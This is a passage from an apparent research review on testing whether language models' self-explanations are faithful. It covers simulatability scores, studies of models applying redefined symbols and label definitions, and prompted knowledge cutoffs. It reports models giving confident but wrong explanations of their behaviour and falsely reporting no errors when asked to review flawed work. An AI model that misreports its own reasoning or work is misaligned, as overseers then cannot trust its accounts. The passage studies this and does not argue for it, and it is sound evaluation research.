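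The metrics scored lower on average with MEMIT, but the scores under the two editing methods were strongly correlated (0.91 for fact-checking, 0.90 for analogies and 0.96 for counting). Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the choice of editing method makes little difference to the results, although they note that the ranking of the metrics changes.

This agreement is weaker than it looks. Counterfactual edits and simulatability score about zero under both methods because they nearly always tie, while most of the other metrics score much higher, and that gap alone is enough to produce a high correlation. Without these two metrics, the correlation recalculated from the published scores is −0.37 for fact-checking, 0.15 for counting and 0.89 for analogies. These figures are imprecise because each covers only six metrics, but there is little sign that the two methods rank the metrics similarly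 on fact-checking or counting. On fact-checking, filler tokens was the best of the six metrics with in-context editing and the worst with MEMIT.

It isn't clear from the disagreement which method is at fault. MEMIT is sensitive to its settings, and Zaman and Srivastava cite earlier work in which in-context editing did consistently better on multi-step reasoning. Methods that implant a belief more deeply, through further training, might provide a more reliable standard. For now, the experiment is good evidence that these metrics are unreliable across models and tasks, but it doesn't show how unreliable each one is.

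### Predicting a model from its explanation

Mayne and colleagues have an observer use a model's explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. This approach, which researchers call counterfactual simulatability, does not require knowing the true reason for an answer.

The observer, usually another language model, also has background knowledge, which makes explanations difficult to score. Suppose a model calls a tomato a fruit "because it develops from the flower and holds seeds", and the observer has to predict what the model will call a cucumber. An observer that knows some botany might predict "fruit" with or without the explanation. If the prediction is right, the explanation may get credit for something the observer already knew.

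The standard remedy is to have the observer predict twice. In the first phase it sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and in the second it also sees the explanation. The difference in accuracy is the gain from the explanation. Mayne and colleagues then divide this gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

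They call the result the normalized simulatability gain. For GPT-5.2, observers were right 72.5% of the time without the explanations and 82.1% with them. The explanations corrected about 35% of the observers' errors, after subtracting any new errors they caused. A negative value would mean the explanations misled the observers overall.

The first phase, without explanations, matters a good deal. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, point out that an influential earlier study by Chen and colleagues ran only the phase with explanations. Hong and Roth ran both, using yes/no questions that require general knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker AI observer's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average, but only by about 15 for a stronger observer, which could already predict more of the answers unaided.

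Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer by 11.9 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 4.8. The gap is smaller but still present when each gain is measured as a share of the possible improvement, about 34% for Qwen3-32B and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. A simulatability score therefore depends on both the explanation and the observer, so scores from different observers are not comparable.

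Subtracting the first phase's result removes only the knowledge that the observer used without help. An explanation can also remind the observer of a relevant fact or do some of its reasoning for it. Both count as gains, even if the explanation is wrong about how the model reached its answer.

One way to measure this is to give the observer an explanation from a different model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) did so with questions about a passage of text, where the answer, if there was one, was always in the prompt. When the observer saw Llama-3-8B's chains of thought, the share of answers it predicted exactly rose by 24.0 percentage points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for other models. Roughly three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the task rather than about Llama. Sometimes a chain of thought gave the answer away. For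 example, one stated that the passage didn't mention the office that the new question asked about.

Mayne and colleagues made a similar swap, using only explanations from models that had given the same original answer. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations achieved a normalized gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for explanations from other families. Models' own explanations were also more useful in the other four families, by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points, but explanations from other families still produced most of the gain. This doesn't show that the explanations are unfaithful, since two models may well reach the same answer for the same reason.

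### What the prompts ask of observers

Instead of using subtraction, a study could give the observer an override instruction, such as "Do not use your own medical knowledge to make this prediction." The prompts in these studies contain no such instruction. For all seven of their datasets, Mayne and colleagues warn the observer that the other party's reasoning "may differ from your beliefs" and ask it to simulate that reasoning. In the prompt about bank customers, they also ask it to follow the other analyst's judgment even where the observer would weigh the factors differently. These instructions specify whose answer to predict, but don't forbid the observer to use its own knowledge.

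Hong and Roth gave a similar instruction to 28 human volunteers, who had to predict what a "robot" would answer rather than state their own belief. Explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

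Karvonen and colleagues use a more neutral format. They give the observer a description of a behaviour, how often it occurs and a proposed edit to the prompt, then ask whether the edit would change that frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The template does not mention the observer's own knowledge. In Zaman and Srivastava's simulatability test, the word "if" is the only hint that the observer should accept the explanation as true.

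Asking for another party's view is sensible but may not be enough, because an observer that knows the usual risk factors for heart disease can't easily predict as though it didn't. Subtraction has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the observer following the instruction. An experimenter could also run the first phase with and without a stronger instruction to see whether the observer's accuracy changes.

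### A positive and a null result

Mayne and colleagues report that explanations from all 18 models they tested improved observers' predictions, with normalized gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions. Nearly all of the pairs described a person by a few standard features and asked for a yes/no judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. In most of these pairs, the second description differed from the first in at most two features.

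One employee was a woman in her thirties with a bachelor's degree, a low salary and less than three years at the company. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave. The strongest risk in GPT-5.2's explanation was her short time at the company, while Claude's explanation emphasised low pay in an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. The researchers then edited her details to give her a postgraduate degree and a few more years at the company. This changed GPT-5.2's prediction but not Claude's. All five observers correctly predicted how each model would respond to the edit when they saw that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

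The description doesn't say that new employees are more likely to leave, so that belief is background knowledge. In the experiment, GPT-5.2's answer responded to the description as its explanation implied, though two features changed at once. An override instruction could test the belief more directly by telling the model to assume that time at a company has no bearing on whether people leave.

Despite the average gain, about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The gain across all models was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, where Gemma-3-12B's explanations made the observers' predictions worse (−30.4%).

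Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit. Their main null result is that none of three tools for reading a model's internal activity improved an observer's predictions. They also tested the explanations that two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, gave of their own behaviour. Five observers, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, first saw only a conversation and then also saw the model's explanation. The explanations did not improve the observers' predictions for either model.

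Training the models to explain themselves didn't reliably help. Karvonen and colleagues trained each model on tens of thousands of explanations from their automated investigations. The new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The two results are compatible because the studies asked for explanations of very different things. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this when they contrast the structured descriptions in the positive study with their own open-ended conversations. When a prompt lists eleven features of an employee, an explanation only has to identify the ones that matter most. In a long conversation, almost any phrase could be the cause, and an explanation may never address the edit that the observer has to judge.

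Their choice of cases probably matters too. They looked for behaviour that a screening model flagged as unexpected, such as the sine wave that replaced a user's data, and a sensible-sounding explanation is least likely to be right about such behaviour. Their false claims were also hard to rule out from general knowledge, since each was a hypothesis that the investigating model had selected as worth testing. The observers had already read the model's full reply, so an explanation had less to add.

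One of their examples closely matches the kind of explanation that override instructions target. A user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 shows and asked it to write a story about two of them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity, which is background knowledge. But the show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies. If popularity was a minor factor, an instruction to ignore it would leave most of the choices unchanged. That result would cast doubt on the explanation, but only reordering the list could show that the order was the main cause.

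## Do models apply a definition that contradicts the usual one?

When a model keeps its answer after an override instruction, that counts against its explanation only if the instruction works. This is easiest to check when the instruction replaces a definition, because the right reply follows from the new one. Several groups have measured how often models give that reply. Most were studying reasoning or obedience rather than explanations, but their results help show how far an experimenter can trust a replacement instruction.

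### When larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. One of the winners, Redefine, gives common symbols a new meaning. For example, a prompt redefines π as 462, so its first digit is 4 rather than 3. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that crowd workers agreed with the official answers on every question in a sample, but larger models were more likely than smaller ones to stick to the usual meaning.

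McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to a strong prior. The prompt contradicts what training stored in the weights, and larger models seem to rely more on their weights in such conflicts. The trend may not hold for today's models, since most of the models in the contest were trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. On several of the winning tasks, Google's PaLM models also got worse with size up to a point and then improved.

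The same year, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tried redefinitions in the programming language Python, where "len" measures the length of something and "print" displays it. A single line of code can swap the two names, and any code after it must use "print" to measure a length. The researchers took 1,000 functions from public code, put a line that swapped two names before each one, and compared two ways of continuing: the original code, which the swap had made wrong, and a corrected version.

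Every model tested gave the wrong version a higher probability every time. In two families, OPT and GPT-3, larger models preferred the wrong version more strongly. Chat models, which had to pick one of the two versions, did little better. Anthropic's models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's, including GPT-4, less than 4%. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the models were consistently going by the usual meaning rather than just being confused by the swap.

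### Redefined constants and units

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) extended Redefine to 15 constants, including π, the speed of light and zero, and to a similar number of units. Some prompts give a constant a new value, such as 4.5, 500 or −10 for π. Others replace it with another constant, so that π becomes the golden ratio (about 1.6) or Planck's constant (less than a billionth of a billionth). The questions range in difficulty from finding the first digit of π, to multiplying π by 3, to calculating the surface area of the Earth.

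They gave these prompts to 19 models and counted how often each one reverted, meaning it gave the answer that would have been right without the redefinition. The table covers the hardest questions, answered in the model's own words, for the two families whose model sizes are known.

| Model | Right before any redefinition | Reverted after an unrealistic new value | Reverted after a swap with a very different constant |
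|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 27% | 27% |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 53% | 53% | 73% |
| Llama 8B | 53% | 13% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 80% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 405B | 73% | 27% | 53% |

The largest model in each family reverted to the usual answer most often. This is partly because a model can revert only to an answer it knows. The three Llama models answered 8, 12 and 11 of the 15 questions correctly before any redefinition, and they reverted on 3, 5 and 8 after the swap. Reversion therefore increased more than their knowledge alone would explain, though the samples are tiny. Mistral Large gave the usual answer more often after the swap (11 of 15) than before it (8 of 15), which suggests that the figures are very noisy.

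Stringli and colleagues summarise this as performance getting worse as models get larger, but they also report that larger models gave more correct answers under the new definitions. The smaller models reverted to the usual definitions less often partly because they more often made other mistakes. An experimenter who wants a model to apply new definitions would still do better with a large one.

How often models reverted to the usual definition depended heavily on the type of redefinition. When a constant had an unrealistic new value, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the newest models in the study, reverted on none of the 15 easiest questions, none of the 15 in the middle and 2 of the 15 hardest. When the constant was swapped with a very different one, it reverted on 5, 1 and 6 questions at those same levels. Stringli and colleagues suspect that naming a second famous constant makes the model recall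 that constant's usual value too. Redefined units, such as a minute of 100 seconds, caused less reverting than redefined constants.

Some of this reverting is arguably reasonable. The question about the Earth's surface area doesn't mention π, and redefining the symbol doesn't change the planet's size. Another of the hardest questions asks for the diagonal of a square with sides of 5 units, after a prompt that redefines the square root of 2 as −2. The official answer must be −10, but a length can't be negative. A model that replies 7.07 may have ignored the instruction, or it may have treated the instruction as a change to a symbol rather than to geometry. McKenzie and colleagues had people check their simpler questions, but Stringli and colleagues ran no human comparison on theirs.

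An experimenter who tests explanations by replacing a definition has to decide what else the replacement changes. Defining "fruit" as "a sweet plant food eaten as dessert" changes which foods the word covers, but not tomatoes themselves. Changing a fact about the world, such as how tomatoes grow, has consequences that the prompt doesn't spell out, and the model has to infer which of them the experimenter intended.

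Changes to the prompt helped only a little. The gap between the best and worst of three prompting styles averaged 16 percentage points on the hardest questions with swapped constants. Asking models to reason step by step didn't reduce reverting. Showing them a few solved examples worked best for about half of the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking mode made little difference. Multiple-choice questions often increased reverting, because the usual answer was among the options. Llama 405B reverted on 14 of the 15 hardest questions with multiple choice, compared with 8 when it answered freely. This is a reason for an override test to let the model answer in its own words.

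### Results from 2026

The closest test of more recent models, in *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026), has only 30 short problems about logic and digital circuits, some of which redefine an operator or component. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro each got 86% of the redefinition problems right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 71%. These percentages fit a set of seven problems, in which case Gemini made just one more mistake than the other two.

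Even capable models sometimes revert to the usual definition. In ordinary Boolean algebra, AB means "A and B", while A + B means "A or B". One problem redefined AB to mean A + B and asked for the simplest form of AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, the expression is always true. GPT and Gemini both simplified it to B, the correct answer under the usual definition. Claude applied the new definition here, but in another problem, which defined a NAND gate as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1 (as an AND gate does), it rejected the definition and kept to the standard behaviour of NAND.

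*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on imaginary physics. In one world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so a steadily pushed block moves at a steady speed and stops as soon as the push ends. The prompts never stated this law, so the models had to work it out from 12 everyday observations, which is harder than obeying a definition. GPT-5.5 found the law and predicted new cases correctly in all five attempts, while Gemini reverted to ordinary physics in four of its five attempts.

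In a harder world in Zhang's study, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value per second. The models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often miscalculated its size because they reverted to standard formulas. When Zhang asked them to review their work, they wrongly reported no error in at least two thirds of the attempts that contained one. If the same thing happens with a stated definition, a model could describe the new rule correctly but calculate with the old one and not notice. An override test could easily miss this failure, though questions with numerical answers would catch it more often than yes/no questions.

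Even a right answer can hide some influence from the old meaning. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave 11 small open models prompts such as a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest", then asked for a word related to "doctor". Under the glossary the answer should be "forest", while the ordinary meaning suggests "hospital". For comparison, Wang replaced "doctor" with a word that has no strong associations here, such as "class", and kept everything else the same. The measure of preference for the right answer is:

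$$S(x) = \log P(\text{forest} \mid x) - \log P(\text{hospital} \mid x)$$

The interference from the old meaning is the average $S$ for the neutral words minus $S$ for "doctor". In one small Gemma model, $S$ was about 16.6 with neutral words and 8.0 with "doctor". The model therefore preferred "forest" by about 17 million to 1 with a neutral word and about 3,000 to 1 with "doctor". Someone reading only the model's answer would miss this difference, because the model still follows the new definition.

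The average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.3 to 2.7, so the familiar word typically cut the odds in favour of the right answer by a factor of about 4 to 15. Interference was larger for words with a stronger pull towards the familiar answer, except when the new meaning was the opposite of the old one. Other things being equal, larger models and those trained to follow instructions showed less interference. The trend with size is the reverse of the one in the Inverse Scaling Prize, although Wang's largest model has only nine billion parameters.

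A redefinition can also wear off within a single prompt. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, using 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words. For example, they told it to read "letter" as "mouse" and then complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%.

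They then put one extra sentence between the instruction and the question. If the sentence used "letter" where "mouse" would normally go, the effect stayed about the same. But an ordinary sentence about a mouse, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", made the model prefer "mouse" again. Without a redefinition, the extra sentences had almost no effect. The model's behaviour is understandable, since a person might also conclude from such a sentence that the speaker had dropped the new convention. But if an experimenter's prompt redefines "fruit" and then includes a passage that calls cucumbers and pumpkins fruits, the passage may cancel the definition. Experimenters could guard against this by leaving such text out or repeating the definition just before the question.

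These four studies suggest that recent models usually apply a replacement definition when it is stated plainly. The reliability of the strongest models is less clear, because the only direct test on leading models used few problems, and the two large experiments on word meanings used open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

### Swapped label definitions

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) studied explanations more directly in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* They asked models to label texts and explain each label, using datasets that already contain explanations for comparison. In one dataset, e-SNLI, each item is a pair of sentences, labelled "entailment" if the first guarantees the second, "contradiction" if the first rules out the second, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "A doctor in blue scrubs performing surgery" contradicts "A doctor is eating lunch". HateXplain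 labels online posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, WellXplain labels posts by the aspect of well-being they concern, and WiCE labels claims by how far a piece of evidence supports them.

The prompt listed a definition for each label. In the main experiment, the researchers shuffled the definitions among the labels. With three labels there are six orders, one right and five wrong. One of the wrong orders swaps the definitions of "neutral" and "contradiction", so a model that applies the definitions should label the surgery pair "neutral".

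They scored the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 for perfect labelling and about 0 for random guessing. With several possible labels, its standard form is:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{c\,s - \sum_k p_k t_k}{\sqrt{\big(s^2 - \sum_k p_k^2\big)\big(s^2 - \sum_k t_k^2\big)}}$$

Here $s$ is the number of texts, $c$ is the number that the model labels correctly, $t_k$ is how often label $k$ occurs in the answer key, and $p_k$ is how often the model predicts it. If there are three labels and each makes up a third of both the key and the predictions, the MCC simplifies to $(3a - 1)/2$, where $a$ is the accuracy. An MCC of 0.83 then corresponds to an accuracy of 89%.

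Each cell in the table gives the MCC with the right definitions and then the average over all the wrong orders.

| Model | e-SNLI | WellXplain | HateXplain | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.35 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.27 | 0.32 / 0.16 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.32 / 0.11 | 0.20 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.03 |

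Swapping the definitions lowered nearly every score. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt. But a lower score isn't enough to show this, because the size of the fall and the answer key also matter.

### What would full obedience score?

Suppose a perfectly accurate model always follows the definitions, and the researchers mark it against the original labels. Three of the five wrong orders swap two definitions and leave the third in place. The model then gets a third of the texts right, for an MCC of 0. The other two orders move all three definitions, so it gets every text wrong and scores −0.5. The average is:

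$$\frac{3 \times 0 + 2 \times (-0.5)}{5} = -0.2$$

A less accurate model that always follows the definitions it is given would average −0.2 times its score with the right definitions. For GPT-4 on e-SNLI, that is −0.17. GPT-4 actually averaged 0.74, much closer to the 0.83 it would have scored by ignoring the swaps.

One can turn this into a rough rate of obedience. Let $M$ be the score with the right definitions and $q$ the share of answers in which the model follows the swapped ones, and suppose that it otherwise ignores them. The expected average with three labels is:

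$$\overline{\mathrm{MCC}} = M\,(1 - 1.2\,q)$$

This gives a $q$ of about 9% for GPT-4 on e-SNLI and about 30% on HateXplain, where the score fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Even these figures may be too high, because contradictory definitions could also lower the score by confusing the model.

The conclusion reverses if the researchers shuffled the answer key along with the definitions. A model that followed the swapped definitions would then keep its full score, and one that ignored them would average −0.2 times that score. The same results would imply that GPT-4 followed the swapped definitions 91% of the time on e-SNLI and 70% on HateXplain.

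Mohammadi and colleagues never state which key they used, but it was probably the original one. In their opening example, the right label is "neutral" and Llama 3 consistently picks whichever label carries the definition of neutral. They call this a misclassification when that definition is attached to a different label, which makes sense only under the original key. They also treat a fall in the score as a sign that models rely on the definitions, but under a shuffled key it would mean that models ignore them. A shuffled key would also mean that Phi-3, which had the lowest score on e-SNLI, followed the definitions more often than the other three models there, at about 97%, which is hard to believe.

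Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion without relying on a shuffled key. They gave the models slightly wrong definitions, such as one under which entailment requires only that the second sentence be *possibly* true. Many neutral pairs fit that definition, so a model that applied it should have relabelled some of them as entailment. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the slightly wrong definitions, the same as with the correct ones.

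GPT-4 therefore probably ignored most of the swapped definitions on e-SNLI and used the labels' usual meanings. This is more consistent with the statement in the paper's abstract that models often default to their internal representations, particularly on general tasks, than with the claim that models prioritise the prompt. The definitions seem to have had more influence on the specialised datasets, but GPT-4's scores there were low to begin with, so the estimates are rough. The version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, so these results don't establish how current models would behave.

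For the smaller models, even the direction of some effects is uncertain. The paper tested correct definitions in three separate experiments, and Mistral 7B scored 0.51, 0.40 and 0.32 on e-SNLI. A fall of 0.03 from swapping the definitions is too small to distinguish from that variation.

A future study could avoid the problem by marking every answer against both keys and reporting how many fit the new definitions, how many fit the usual meanings and how many fit neither. Stringli and colleagues did roughly this when they separated reverted answers from other mistakes, which makes their results easier to interpret.

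### The explanations and a refusal

The swapped definitions were well suited to testing explanations. If GPT-4 still labels the surgery pair "contradiction" after the prompt has given that word the definition of neutral, it could explain the label by citing the prompt's definition, which would be unfaithful, or the usual meaning, which would reveal that it had ignored the instruction. But Mohammadi and colleagues scored explanations only when the prompt gave correct definitions or none, so the study doesn't show which explanation GPT-4 would give.

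Their measure would not have answered the question either. For three of the datasets, they used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases an explanation shares with a reference explanation. An explanation can closely resemble the reference and still be wrong about why the model chose the label.

Adding expert-written definitions barely changed GPT-4's ROUGE scores (from 0.21 to 0.20 on e-SNLI, for instance). Definitions that the model itself wrote after seeing similar examples from the dataset had much larger effects. On WellXplain, they raised Llama 3's explanation score from 0.04 to 0.40 and its MCC for the labels from 0.29 to 0.44. In other cases, explanation scores rose but labelling did not improve. With expert definitions and solved examples on HateXplain, GPT-4's explanation score rose from 0.05 to 0.31, while its MCC fell from 0.33 to 0.30.

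Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that models may produce explanations and labels through partly separate subsystems. If so, a definition could change how a model explains its decision without changing the decision. But the scores don't establish this, because seeing examples may just have taught the models to phrase their explanations more like the references.

A separate experiment used entirely wrong definitions, such as "contradiction" for cases where the second sentence must be true. On e-SNLI, GPT-4 pointed out the inconsistency and declined to choose labels. None of the other models did this, and GPT-4 still gave labels on the other three datasets. Llama 3 still labelled e-SNLI, but its score fell to 0.08, from 0.36 with correct definitions. An experimenter should count refusals separately from unchanged answers, because a refusal is a side effect of the instruction and provides no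 evidence about the original explanation.

### Codebooks and label names

Social scientists face the same problem when they use language models to label text. They normally write a codebook that defines each category in enough detail for different people to label the same text the same way. A codebook for political speeches might count a speech as "populist" only if it sets ordinary people against an elite. A model can label a speech "populist" and cite the codebook in its explanation, even though it relied on the word's usual meaning. Caltech warns that a model can label data with high confidence while using the wrong framework.

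When the codebook and the ordinary meaning agree, good labels don't show which one the model used. In Mohammadi and colleagues' study, adding the expert definitions raised GPT-4's score from 0.41 to 0.46 on WellXplain and from 0.33 to 0.36 on HateXplain. GPT-4 had no definitions in the first condition, so it could have achieved most of its accuracy from the label names alone. The definitions raised Mistral 7B's score on HateXplain from 0.01 to 0.12 but nearly halved Llama 3's on WellXplain, from 0.29 to 0.16. Only cases where the definition and the name conflict can separate their effects, and HateXplain is the closest to such a test here. If the estimate of 30% is about right, GPT-4 mostly followed the names.

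Earlier work also found that label names strongly influence models' answers. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite experiments in which researchers gave models examples with randomly assigned labels, which often made little difference to the results. The models seem to have used the examples to recognise a familiar task and then relied on what the labels normally mean.

Researchers with a codebook can reduce this pull by replacing the category names with arbitrary ones. A model that correctly labels speeches as "category K" must be getting the meaning from the definition. Wang's comparison supports this, since the models adopted a new meaning more firmly for a word with no competing associations. Renaming is less useful for testing an explanation. If the original question was whether a tomato is a fruit, asking whether it is a "category K" removes the word that may have triggered the original answer.

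## Do models stop using a fact when told to?

Besides definitions, explanations often cite facts, such as who directed a film or when an event took place. To test these explanations, an experimenter has to replace the fact or forbid the model to use it. Recent models replace a single fact very reliably. They are worse at ignoring one, especially when the question doesn't mention the fact but the answer depends on it.

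### Replacing a fact

The standard experiment puts a false statement in the prompt and checks whether the answer follows the statement or the model's memory. Early results seemed to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts a 2021 study in which models kept the remembered answer about 47% of the time with a 2024 study in which they adopted the false answer about 96% of the time. The difference is probably due to the quality of the passages. The 2021 study swapped a name in a real passage, and the rest of the passage still fitted the old name. The 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

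Jeripity Venkata then tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with a one-sentence document that gave a wrong answer of the right type, such as another director's name. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the least popular third of the facts, measured by Wikipedia page views, and the second is for the most popular third. The last two columns come from a smaller run of 100 questions.

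| Model | Document alone | After the model has answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 99% | 95% / 72% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 99% | 95% / 71% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 96% / 95% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 94% | 64% / 43% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% / 72% | 85% / 54% | 100% | 51% |

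When the false sentence preceded the question, every model except Llama 4 adopted it at least 94% of the time, even for famous facts. In some of these cases the models had no correct answer to give up, since they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document. But in a version of the test that restated GPT-5.5's earlier answer, it adopted the false one 98% of the time whether its earlier answer had been right or wrong. Llama 4 gave up its wrong answers more often (83%) than its right ones (57%).

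The models followed the instruction less often when they had already answered the question in the same conversation. Claude and GPT-5.5 then kept their own answer for more than a quarter of the famous facts. The comparison is imperfect because the second message also began with a remark that a new source disagreed, which may have made the models less likely to accept the replacement. Still, an experimenter who wants a replacement to work should start a new conversation instead of adding the instruction below the model's first answer.

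When told to use only the document and no prior knowledge, all five models followed the document every time. Telling Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini to rely on their own knowledge reversed the result, so these models were responding to the instructions. DeepSeek V3 still followed the document 71% of the time when told to rely on its own knowledge. Its perfect score under the first instruction may therefore be due largely to a tendency to repeat whatever the prompt contains.

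The replacement should also be believable. A few of the false sentences that Llama 4 rejected were absurd, including the claim that US senator Rand Paul's father was an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE.

### Asking for someone else's opinion

Experimenters can also get a model to accept a false passage by attributing it to someone. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, put the passage after the words "Bob said" and ended the question with "in Bob's opinion?" They reasoned that people can often answer a factual question from memory, but have to read what Bob said to know what he thinks.

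They tested this on text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using questions that it could answer correctly without a passage. The passages supported a false answer. If $p_o$ is the share of replies containing the original answer and $p_s$ the share containing the substituted one, the memorisation ratio is:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The ratio is 0 for a model that always follows the passage. It was 35.2% with a plain prompt, 16.6% when the question ended "based on the given text", and 11.0% with Bob. Adding an instruction to read the passage lowered it to 9.1%, and adding worked examples with other false passages lowered it to 3.0%. But with the plain prompt, examples based on true passages raised the ratio to 53.3%, perhaps because they taught the model that its memory would agree with the text.

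One of their passages replaced Lady Gaga with "Bosco" as the performer at the 2017 Super Bowl but left in a reference to her album *Joanne*. The model answered "Lady Gaga" with the plain prompt and "Bosco" with the Bob prompt. Leftover clues like the album could explain why models in the 2021 study sometimes didn't answer with the swapped names.

The opinion prompt is less useful for testing explanations because the model is answering a different question. A model can report that Bob considers the tomato a vegetable without setting aside anything it knows, so its reply is little evidence of why it called the tomato a fruit.

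### Telling a model that its memory ends in 2020

Most of the evidence on suppression comes from research on forecasting. Researchers want to test whether a model can predict share prices or elections by asking about past ones, but the model's training data may include the outcomes. A simple remedy is a prompted knowledge cutoff, an instruction to answer as though the model had learned nothing after a certain date.

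Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, wrote two such prompts. The main one states that the model's memory ends on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it never learned anything later, even if the information seems obvious. It also asks for the answer alone, without an explanation. They tried the prompts on three sets of questions:

- **Direct facts (675 questions).** Is TikTok accessible in India? India banned the app in 2020, so under a 2020 cutoff the answer should change from no to yes.
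- **Word meanings (303 words).** What does "TikTok" mean? With a cutoff around 2010, the model should describe the sound of a clock.
- **Causal questions (689 questions).** In what year will the Tokyo Olympics take place? With a cutoff of 2018, the answer should be 2020, because the pandemic that delayed the games until 2021 had not happened.

Averaged over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, the success rate was 82.5% on direct facts, 70.0% on word meanings and 19.2% on causal questions.

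The figure for word meanings is less impressive than it looks. Gao and colleagues converted each definition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computed how far it leaned towards the older sense:

$$s(o) = \frac{\cos(o, y_{\text{old}})}{\cos(o, y_{\text{old}}) + \cos(o, y_{\text{new}})}$$

Here $o$ is the model's definition, $y_{\text{old}}$ and $y_{\text{new}}$ are the reference definitions, and $\cos$ measures how similar two definitions are. The instruction counted as a success if it raised $s$ by any amount, so a definition could remain entirely modern and still pass. If the instruction changed the wording only at random, about half of the definitions would pass.

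### Why causal questions are the hardest

The model can usually answer a direct question by retrieving an older fact. For example, plenty of text from before 2020 shows people in India using TikTok. The Olympics question is harder because it never mentions the pandemic. The model has to recognise that the answer it remembers, 2021, resulted from an event it is supposed to know nothing about, and then work out what someone in 2018 would have expected. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) also reports that prompts fail when the forbidden information is causally related to the prediction, and it trains models to respect the cutoff instead.

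Most tests of explanations resemble these causal questions. "Is a tomato a fruit?" doesn't ask for the botanical definition, but if the model's explanation is true, the definition is a cause of its answer, just as the pandemic is a cause of "2021". A high success rate on direct questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will stop relying on a premise when told to.

Models that reason at length before answering did much better on the causal questions. With the main prompt, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72% of them, compared with 15% for DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 48%, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. Reasoning made much less difference on direct facts.

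### Recalling the cutoff before answering

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the main prompt by having the model write a sentence before its answer. In Self-Recall, the model restates the restriction, for example "My knowledge is limited to information publicly available up to December 31, 2004." In Question-Recall, it summarizes relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years, or states that there are none. The model can also do both, restating the restriction first.

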